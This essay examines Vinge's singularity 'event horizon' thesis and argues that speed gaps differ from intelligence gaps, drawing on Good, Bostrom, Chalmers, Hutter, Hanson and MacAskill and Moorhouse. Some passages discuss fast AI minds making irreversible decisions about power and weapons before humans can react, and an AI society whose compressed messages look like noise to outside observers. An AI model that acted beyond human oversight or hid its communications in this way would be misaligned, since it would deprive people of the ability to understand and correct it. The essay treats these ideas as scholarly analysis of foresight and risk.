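# The singularity as an event horizon: why it depends on a gap in intelligence and not in speed

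## What "singularity" and "event horizon" mean in this argument

The technological singularity is the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, together with the change in the world that follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its present name in the early 1980s. He also claimed that people cannot foresee what the world will be like once such minds exist. This claim is usually called the event horizon thesis, because writers often compare the limit on foresight to the event horizon of a black hole, a surface that light from inside cannot cross to reach an outside observer.

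The thesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong horizon claim is that people cannot know the future beyond the singularity. The weak horizon claim is only that this future is less understandable than past futures were, and in a new way. Both claims go beyond the ordinary difficulty of forecasting. Nobody in 1800 could have described the world of 1950, even though the people who built it had minds much like those of people in 1800.

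### Vinge's claim

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, which quotes the interview, the word first appeared in print in this sense in a short opinion piece he wrote for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew his evidence from his work as a science fiction writer. He thought realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a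 century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

The full argument came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the world was close to a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four routes to such entities: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the person and the machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up once such entities drove it, and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. He called this event a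 singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

According to the 2001 interview, the models would fail because the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". The reasoning seems to be that in every forecast of technology or society so far, people have predicted what other people would invent and want. All such models assume, usually without stating it, that the minds involved are human, and the singularity would make that assumption false.

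That is a real reason to doubt old models, but it does not show that the future is unknowable. Termite mounds don't originate with us either, and biologists predict them rather well. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the new source of invention is more capable than humans, not merely foreign to them. Vinge supplied this premise with an analogy in which superhuman minds stand to humans as humans stand to animals. His wording sometimes obscures the point, because his comparison of humans with animals dwelt on speed. Natural selection tests its solutions in the world itself, whereas people run through "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Yet later in the same essay he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind run faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in more than clock speed, and he thought the best guesses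 about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

Vinge also wavered over how much to claim. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", which is the strong horizon claim. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on the idea from about a dozen writers and scientists. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is the weak horizon claim. He noticed that his critics used to doubt that anyone could build a human-equivalent mind, whereas most of them now doubted that a superhuman one would be unknowable. He called the mild form of his claim still very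 credible. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong form, though over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's explosion

Popular accounts often trace the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, from August 2026, credits him with first conceiving it in the 1950s. The attribution comes from a tribute that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster, and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

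Vinge used von Neumann's word, "singularity", for a different idea. He observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal human progress, only more of it. Vinge considered superhumanity essential, and without it he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. In the 2001 interview, however, he allowed that von Neumann had also foreseen a situation that nobody could know in advance. Ulam's paraphrase hardly supports this, because it describes the end of a way of life, which a person can foresee quite clearly.

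In a 1965 essay, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

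Vinge thought that Good had captured the runaway growth of intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Their arguments also differ in substance. Good's concerns how fast and how far intelligence would grow, and has no premise about what people can foresee. Runaway growth and unpredictability can each occur without the other. An explosion could lead to an outcome that everyone expected, while a single superhuman mind that never improved itself might still baffle everyone who tried to predict it.

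### Separating the claims

Vinge did not keep these ideas separate. In the 1993 essay he called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and a little later he called the intellectual runaway its essence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the commentators of 1998, found three distinct claims in Vinge's writing: that change will become extremely fast (which Bostrom called "Verticality"), that superintelligence will arise, and that people cannot predict what lies beyond. If the first two came true but prediction turned out to be possible, one could say either that there was no singularity or that Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, but thought people should settle it before they argue. Vinge replied, in part, that very fast change was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

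Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that this is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could ever gain knowledge of the later world, not just that nobody knows much about it now. A person who believed it would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because they couldn't anticipate what any present action would lead to. A year earlier, in an email headed *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had noted an odder consequence. If "singularity" means the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, he wrote, then it is relative to the observer, and it would not occur for him if he found some meaningful prediction to make, however wildly everything else was accelerating.

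In this argument, "singularity" is best used only for the event, meaning the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows. The event horizon thesis is then a claim about that event, and it can be false. If the definition also included unpredictability, the thesis would be true by definition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, instead sorted people who talk about the singularity into three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

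| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive, AI included. |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind. | To know what a superhuman intelligence would do, you must be at least that smart yourself, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. |
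| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process climbs to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

The core claims support one another, so one can believe that change accelerates, that it will produce minds better than ours, and that those minds will accelerate it further. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by trying to outguess a superhuman mind. He also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds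 that progress would leave the old curve as soon as the minds doing the research ran at the speed of transistors. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim in turn contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because saying that the process will climb steeply until it reaches physical limits is a fairly detailed prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the advocate of the whole Event Horizon school, including its strong claim. Yudkowsky supported that claim with a comparison to the chess computer Deep Blue. The phrase "absolutely unpredictable" is stronger than anything in Vinge's two points of 1998, which are closer to the core claim. Later summaries tend to combine the two claims. For example, *Event Horizon Thesis*, steven0461's entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, includes both the weak claim, that superintelligence will have results unpredictable "in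 a way qualitatively different" from those of other technologies, and the strong claim, that we cannot see beyond the singularity.

### The black-hole image

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* gives the common version, in which a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists' description of a black hole also includes a singularity. The Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor explains that when a large enough star collapses, gravity becomes so strong that escaping would require moving faster than light. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape. The singularity is at the centre, where the collapsed matter would be infinitely dense.

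The horizon and the singularity are different places, and they stand for different kinds of ignorance. The theory of gravity still works at the horizon, but an outside observer receives no signal from within, whereas at the singularity, in the centre, the theory itself breaks down. Vinge used both images. His "knotted space-time" of 1983 fits the singularity, as does his talk of models that people must discard. But he also wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which is much more like a horizon.

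Asked about the word "singularity" in 1998, Vinge said he meant a place where a smooth, simple model breaks down and a more complicated description becomes necessary, not that anything becomes infinite. He agreed with one commentator that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. Vinge (2005), in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, repeated the point and added that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Taken literally, this explanation favours the weak horizon claim, because it implies that a more complicated description exists and leaves open whether people can find and use it.

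### No view beyond, and no return

"Event horizon" has a second popular sense, and the two senses were confused in a 2025 discussion under a blog post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner had used the term for the limit of what he could predict about a world with advanced AI. The essayist Gwern objected in the comments that an event horizon is a point of no return. An astronaut can cross the horizon of a very massive black hole unharmed, see nothing unusual and keep making good predictions until reaching the singularity. Gwern argued that "singularity" is the word for a place where prediction fails, and that Vinge chose it for that reason. Sumner conceded that he had used the wrong term, and compared himself to people who say "light years" when they mean a long time.

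He may have conceded too much, because Gwern described the horizon only as a traveller crossing it would experience it. For an observer who stays outside, the horizon does limit what can be seen, and people who wonder today about a world with superhuman minds are in that observer's position. Physics allows both senses, but they make different claims about the future. One is that we cannot turn back after a certain point, and the other is that we cannot see what lies beyond it. Either can be true without the other; for example, a canoeist who has drifted past the last landing place above a waterfall cannot go back, but she can still see the falls.

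Most prominent uses since 2025 have been in the canoeist's sense of a point of no return. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's head, Altman (2025), wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He can't have meant that the future had become impossible to predict, because he went on to forecast systems that work out novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, when people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He found it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he expected to experience the change as "one smooth curve", which is nearly the opposite of a point where a model breaks down. Fortune (2025) took his event horizon to be the threshold at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman was more careful, calling the current use of AI tools in AI research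 only a "larval version" of self-improvement.

Elon Musk had posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" earlier that year. The post is too short to settle what he meant. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* explains his "singularity" as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, so the event horizon is presumably the brink of that point. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom's fuller description of the image from the summer of 2026. He said that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the horizon without warning and is cut off for good from the rest of the universe, while everything still seems the same as before.

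By then executives had moved on to the word "singularity". Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity and Why Does Sam Altman Say We Are ...*. The older sense survives in the press, and Live Science explained the singularity as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance. Even if Altman is right that the process has started and nobody will stop it, that would not settle how far ahead people can predict. The answer depends on what would set a greater mind apart from a human one, and whether speed alone could do it.

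## What a faster mind changes, and what stays within view

### Weak superhumanity and Bostrom's three forms

A speed gap is a difference in how fast two minds do the same kind of thinking. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for the faster mind, and introduced it by asking readers to imagine dealing with people who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed. Vinge could not say exactly what it would be, so instead of defining it, he gave the example of a dog whose mind runs very fast for a thousand years without reaching any human insight. He also said that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to use the weak model.

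A mind running a million times faster than ours, the factor Vinge uses, gets about 11.6 days of thought out of each second on our clocks, and a million years out of each of our years.

| Speed relative to a human mind | Thought in one outside second | In one outside day | In one outside year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 seconds | 10 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
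| 10,000 times | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 1,000,000 years |

Bostrom gave the best-known picture of such a mind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation (a working copy of a particular human brain, run on a computer) could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours while ordering a replacement, reading a couple of papers and taking a nap. Several hours is somewhat too long, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at that speed.

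In these examples, the emulation doesn't need to have any thought that its friend couldn't have. Similarly, Vinge allowed that somebody might build a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware if they accepted that it would be "literally slow". That mind could still work out whatever a person can.

It is less clear that one mind could use all the time in the table. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million-fold speed is tens of thousands of years of experience. He was more pessimistic in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version of his essay, where he remarked that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running a million times faster would reach that point in a day or two of outside time. A society of fast minds could avoid this problem by replacing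 its members, as ours does.

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*, wiki entry). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

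For the question of foresight, collective superintelligence mostly belongs with speed superintelligence, so only the gaps in speed and quality remain to consider. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the two on the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. A group also needs a task it can split up, and it loses time to communication. The guide therefore suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence can do at least as well at anything a collective can do. Its one possible exception is that groups combine people's different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

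The guide also reports that Bostrom expects large speed gaps because computer components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These speeds are for components rather than whole minds, but they make Vinge's figure of a million look less arbitrary.

### The speed explosion

A speed gap might be self-reinforcing. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this possibility the speed explosion and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion. He traced the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early artificial intelligence researcher, and quoted a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996.

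Yudkowsky began with the observation that computing speed doubled about every two years. He took this to mean that a doubling costs two years of designers' work. Now suppose that AIs as capable as human engineers take over the design, and that they run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year on the outside clock, and the one after that takes six months. The times add up to a finite total:

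2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, the designers think 2ⁿ times as fast as they did at the start, and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. Their speed at the moment of each doubling is therefore 4/(4 − t) times their starting speed, where t is the number of years elapsed. This expression goes to infinity at t = 4, as 1/x does at x = 0, so it has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Almost all of the speedup comes at the end. The tenth doubling, which makes the designers about a thousand times faster than people, comes a day and a half before the four years are up, and the twentieth, which makes them about a million times faster, comes two minutes before.

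Chalmers pointed out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, although they would work well together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as its designers and 10% more intelligent, there would be infinitely many generations within four years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. After twenty generations, the machines would be about a million times as fast but less than seven times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. Chalmers also stipulated that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence.

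Chalmers noted that speed cannot keep doubling forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even in a classical universe with finite energy. No signal travels faster than light, so a signal needs some minimum time to cross a computer of a given size, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change state. Chalmers still thought that speed might go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near these limits.

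The series would probably fail much earlier, because it counts the two years of each cycle as pure thinking, when someone also has to build the chips. If three months of every cycle go to construction work that doesn't speed up, no cycle can take less than three months, and the sum has no finite limit. The result is steady exponential growth with a doubling time of about three months, which is very fast but contains no singularity. Yudkowsky later doubted that computing speed was what limited chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he asked what would happen to Moore's Law if Intel's engineers had much older or much newer computers on their desks. He guessed that the doubling time would go from eighteen months to something like nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. That case is milder than the one in his series, since the engineers still think at human speed.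 Chalmers reported that by 2010 the 1996 essay was labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

The essay combined the speed series with a much larger claim. In *Sites*, the email announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) said it aimed to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The speed series doesn't support this claim, because it concerns designers of human ability who go on doing human design work, and we can calculate their speed on any given date by adding fractions.

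### Inside and outside a faster world

Marcus Hutter, known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, asked in a reply to Chalmers what people would experience if such an explosion happened. In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of minds that live inside computers. He called these minds insiders and the ordinary humans watching from the physical world outsiders.

Suppose first that the computers speed up the minds and their virtual world by the same factor. No experiment inside that world could reveal the change, because its clocks, conversations and sunsets would all speed up equally. The minds could detect it only by looking outside, where everything would seem to have slowed down.

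Suppose next that only one mind speeds up and the world around it does not. (Speeding up only the world is equivalent to slowing the mind.) The faster mind can think more between observations, like a chess player who has a week for each move against an opponent who has a minute. Its decisions may well improve. How far extra thinking time can substitute for ability is a separate question, but more thought does not by itself make a decision incomprehensible to slower minds.

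The outsiders see a blur, but with good enough instruments they can record what happens inside and play it back slowly. At the right speed they would see people talking, trading and quarrelling at an ordinary pace.

These steps suggest that speed alone does not create a horizon. If fast minds differ from ours only in how fast they think, they want the kinds of things people want and make the kinds of mistakes people make, so their history is human history happening faster. Whatever economists, historians and psychologists have correctly learned about people still applies to them.

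The argument goes slightly too far, because nobody could speed up everything. Light, falling cups and growing crops would keep their old pace. Even if fast minds were otherwise like ours, they would face new circumstances, so their history would not simply be ours sped up. But social scientists routinely study familiar minds in unfamiliar circumstances. Here they would need to work out what changes when thinking speeds up relative to everything else, and one economist has written a book attempting this.

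### *The Age of Em* as a test case

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) described a world in which emulations of human brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Hanson, who also gathered the comments on Vinge's idea in 1998, wrote the book partly to answer people who say that nobody can know the future after such a disruption. He assumed that ems are cheap, then repeatedly applied standard results from physics, computer science and economics until he had a detailed and consistent picture.

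Robin Hanson assumes that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding it well, then copy the emulation, or "em", and run it at different speeds. Because brains are complex and poorly understood, he assumes nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and that markets are mostly competitive and lightly regulated. The limit on redesign matters most here because it keeps ems human. They can think faster than we do but are hardly more intelligent, except that the economy selects for people who are already about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists.

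The predictions follow from these assumptions by fairly ordinary reasoning. Anyone can copy a trained worker a million times, so labour stops being scarce, and competition drives wages down to within roughly a factor of four of what it costs to rent the hardware. Most ems work most of the time and live near subsistence. Biological humans, who cannot earn a living at those wages, live off their investments. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed. Hanson expected a typical speed of about a thousand times human, with managers and programmers running faster and retired ems much slower. At the typical speed, a body that feels natural to control is about a millimetre tall.

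The speed of light also shapes the ems' cities. Two ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to converse without an awkward delay. This distance is inversely proportional to their speed, so ems at a million times human speed would have to be within 15 metres. Physical travel seems very slow to them, which encourages local production and strongly discourages space travel.

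Hanson estimated that the economy would double every few weeks or every month. He based this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new goods, and on the jumps in growth rates when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* compares this with the present world economy, which doubles about every 15 years. Hanson attributed the faster growth mainly to factories being able to turn out workers as quickly as machines, and denied that fast thinking was the main cause. He expected the whole era to last a year or two.

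An economy that changes too fast for humans to follow would seem fairly stable to many of the ems living in it. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through about 83 years while the economy doubles once. In the em's subjective time, the economy grows several times more slowly than ours, and an era of a year or two lasts longer than the Middle Ages. Hanson found that only ems slower than a thousand times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

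Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, showed how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest ems. Running an em at half speed halves its computing cost, but its memories take up the same storage at any speed. Slowing down therefore saves money until storage becomes the larger cost, and very little after that. Hanson used the relative prices of processors and memory, and estimates of how much of each a brain needs, to put the slowest ems at around a ten-billionth of human speed. An em that had run at that rate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Although the estimate is very rough, with a range of eight orders of magnitude, a person can dispute each step of the reasoning.

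Hanson did not claim that his book got everything right. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10% overall. In Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the interviewer reminded him that he had put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. The Slate Star Codex reviewer still found the amount of detail strange, and mentioned two pages on what swear words the far future might use. That detail doesn't show that the forecast is right, and nobody can check it. Its assumption about the order of events already looks wrong, because AI that isn't copied from a brain has come a long way and nobody has emulated a human brain.

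I think the book still works as a test of the argument about speed, because reviewers who disliked Hanson's conclusions could say which assumption they rejected. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on Bet On It, complained that the whole analysis tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me", and that only about 2% of the book concerns the biological humans who would live through the era. He also expected employers to choose robot-like people to copy, which would make talk of ems' love lives and religion silly. These objections are about what ems would be like, and none depends on how fast they think. If Caplan is right about which workers would be copied, he has himself made a prediction about the em world.

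A more serious reason for doubt comes from the blog Cold Takes, which argues that digital people could produce a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation "deeply unfamiliar from today's vantage point". Minds that people can copy, pause and delete might build institutions with no precedent, even if every mind were human. Hanson covered a year or two of that history and set the very distant future aside. His method has less evidence to draw on as institutions move further from any that economists have studied. But a forecast of ordinary human history over several thousand years would have the same problem.

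### When the slow observer falls behind

Hutter himself concluded that greater speed would obscure the outsiders' view. If insiders live a thousand times faster than outsiders, after one year the outsiders have recorded a thousand years of events but had time to watch only one year at normal speed. The backlog grows by 999 years every year. More viewers would help, but each would know only a fragment, and someone would have to combine the fragments at human speed. As the insiders speed up further, the outsiders' instruments eventually fail to capture the events at all, leaving only coarse statistical or thermodynamic measurements, such as how much heat the computers give off.

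Hutter also argued that an efficient society would compress its messages as far as possible to avoid wasting capacity. Compression works by removing patterns, because any pattern lets the sender say the same thing in fewer symbols. A perfectly compressed message has no patterns left, so it looks exactly like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. Outsiders might therefore mistake the most intelligent society that ever existed for an interesting physical process. Hutter concluded that intelligent interaction between insiders and outsiders would become impossible after a brief period, even though insiders could for a time pass information out at a rate that people can absorb.

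The noise argument is sound but limited, and it depends very little on speed. A compressed file on an ordinary laptop also looks like noise, and its owner reads it by running the right program. Outsiders would lack the decoding method, but somebody could give it to them, and they would then be back to the problem of the backlog.

Outsiders could also learn a good deal without working through the whole backlog. Historians know a good deal about the last thousand years because they read summaries, take samples and ignore most of what happened. Hanson replied to Hutter in Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity* with two earlier cases, foragers outside farming societies and farmers outside industrial cities. In both, change was faster on the inside, and the outsiders' difficulties grew as it sped up. But farmers never lost all ability to understand cities. Hutter's outsiders would have far more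 difficulty than those farmers because the ratio of speeds is far larger, but the difference would be one of degree.

Deadlines are a bigger problem. A president cannot spend ten years studying a ten-day crisis, as a historian can. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimated that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because efficiency improves ten-fold and hardware grows 2.5-fold, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does about as much of the research as humans do, total research effort therefore starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. In a summary of the paper, they said they would expect very rapid progress even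 if AI did not improve its own software in a feedback loop and companies soon stopped adding computing power.

The forecast involves greater numbers and probably greater ability as well as greater speed, but their illustration isolates the effect of speed. They asked readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course.

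MacAskill and Moorhouse granted the argument's main point about speed, that if every historical process accelerated equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. But they expected the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up a great deal, while drug development and particle physics would have to wait for slow experiments. People and their institutions would hardly speed up. They compared this with a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People in that world are as intelligent as we are, and each new invention is as intelligible as it was in real life, but they have a tenth of the time to understand it.

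A tenfold speedup is small for this subject. At a thousand times normal speed the missile crisis would last 19 minutes, and at a million times it would last about one second, too short for any human to take part.

### Too late to see, and unable to see

Kennedy with 20 minutes and Vinge's dog with a thousand years both fail to understand something, but more time would help only Kennedy. We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by pausing events and giving the observer the records and unlimited time to study them. An observer who eventually understands had only lacked time, but if no amount of time is enough, the gap is one of intelligence.

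Vinge's thesis is about prediction, and faster change shortens how far ahead people can predict, measured in calendar time. Suppose, generously, that people can foresee the broad course of human affairs twenty years ahead. If history ran ten times faster, they could foresee only two years with the same skill. At a thousand times the speed they could foresee about a week, and at a million times about ten minutes. At either of those last two speeds, anyone who asked in January what the world would be like in December would get no useful answer, and might reasonably say that there was a wall across the future.

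Forecasting one year of a history that runs a thousand times faster means forecasting a thousand years of the usual kind, which people have always been bad at. Speed alone therefore only brings a familiar kind of ignorance closer, while the weak horizon claim requires the future to be less understandable in a new way. Speed supports the strong claim even less, since anything outsiders could work out from slowed-down recordings is knowable to people, even if they learn it too late to use it.

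Understanding events too late can do as much damage as being unable to understand them. Fast minds could decide who owns what, which weapons exist and who gives the orders while everyone else is still reading the first reports, and some of those decisions would be hard to reverse. A speed gap could therefore produce a point of no return, the other popular sense of "event horizon", without putting anything beyond human understanding.

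A gap in speed may become a gap in intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that his three forms of superintelligence differ in their direct abilities but not their indirect ones, because each could eventually build the others. If designing a strongly superhuman mind would take human researchers a thousand years, researchers running a million times faster would need about nine hours. People could predict those researchers quite well and still have no idea what to expect from the mind the researchers built.

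## The dog that could never grasp relativity

### Dogs, goldfish and relativity

A mind can remain permanently beyond human understanding only if it differs from ours in more than speed. The usual argument that such a difference is possible compares people with animals, and its best-known form is Vinge's sped-up dog. Vinge discussed the dog in only two sentences and a parenthesis, and he assumed that a thousand years of dog life would yield no human insight. In the parenthesis he added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, so he evidently thought its wiring held it back.

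In 1998, the philosopher Max More listed some things that even a very fast dog couldn't do, including playing chess, solving differential equations and reading Vinge's novels. He concluded that if speed does so little for a dog, running a human-level AI faster won't by itself produce a strongly superhuman one. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, had already asked a mailing list whether a human or a dog brain would become a superintelligence if it merely ran fast enough. Hutter wrote that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs also differ from worms in more than speed. He conceded that nobody can say exactly what makes people more intelligent.

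When he spoke about the singularity, Vinge often used a goldfish instead of a dog. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes him on what would happen if a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997. Somebody could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would stay "permanently clueless". Twain stands for ordinary technical progress, and the goldfish for progress after the singularity.

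Vinge returned to the goldfish in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. He said he was probably more firmly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He also allowed that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way, and recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982, "I intend to ride that curve". Moravec expected to become smarter himself, like the rewired dogs, so the comparison applies only to people who stay as they are.

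None of these versions mentions relativity. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* clearly states the one that does, and gives it as a main reason why people expect an event horizon. The argument is that nobody should expect a pack of dogs to invent the theory of relativity, or even Newtonian mechanics, no matter how long they tried, and that we are like the dogs compared with self-improving AIs. The essay then rejects this argument, holding that people could understand anything such AIs understood, given enough centuries.

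### The argument in four steps

With the animals' names taken out of the conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some truths lie beyond a dog, however long it thinks.
2. The cause is the kind of mind a dog has, and not the speed at which that mind runs.
3. There could be minds that stand to us as we stand to dogs.
4. So some truths, and some plans that depend on them, lie beyond us.

The conclusion follows, but mainly because premise 3 already contains it. Anyone who agrees that a mind's intelligence could compare to ours exactly as ours compares to a dog's has agreed that it could know truths we would never understand. The dog example makes that premise believable because it is a real case of such a gap. How much it supports the premise depends on what caused the gap between dogs and people, and on whether the same cause could produce another gap above us.

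The conclusion includes plans because truths we can't grasp wouldn't, on their own, make forecasting harder. There may be facts about very large numbers that no human could ever understand, and they may never affect anyone's life. By contrast, a dog on its way to be vaccinated has no idea that microbes exist, even though they are the reason for the trip.

Premise 3 is also only about what is possible. The singularity requires somebody to build such a mind, and the dog example doesn't support that further claim.

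### Four things that "grasp" can mean

Grasping a result can mean checking that it is right, following an explanation of it, discovering it, or predicting it. People and animals often have some of these abilities but not others. A physics student can follow Einstein's 1905 argument even if they had no chance of discovering it. A sniffer dog can check whether a suitcase contains explosives without being able to follow an explanation of the chemistry.

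Some versions of the comparison concern discovering ideas, while others concern understanding them. Foresight Institute's pack of dogs fails to invent relativity. Vinge's dog also fails at discovery, since he asked what a thousand years of its own efforts would add up to. The goldfish fails to understand a willing teacher's explanations.

People often fail to discover ideas that they could understand. Hendrik Lorentz, among the best physicists of his time, had most of the equations of special relativity by 1904 but didn't draw Einstein's conclusion about time from them. He had no trouble following that conclusion once Einstein published it. If premise 1 is only that dogs would never discover relativity, the matching conclusion is that some truths are too hard for us to find, though we might learn them in an afternoon from a mind that had found them. We would then be much better off than the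 goldfish. To support anything like a horizon, premise 1 has to be that a dog could never follow relativity, even with a patient teacher and unlimited time.

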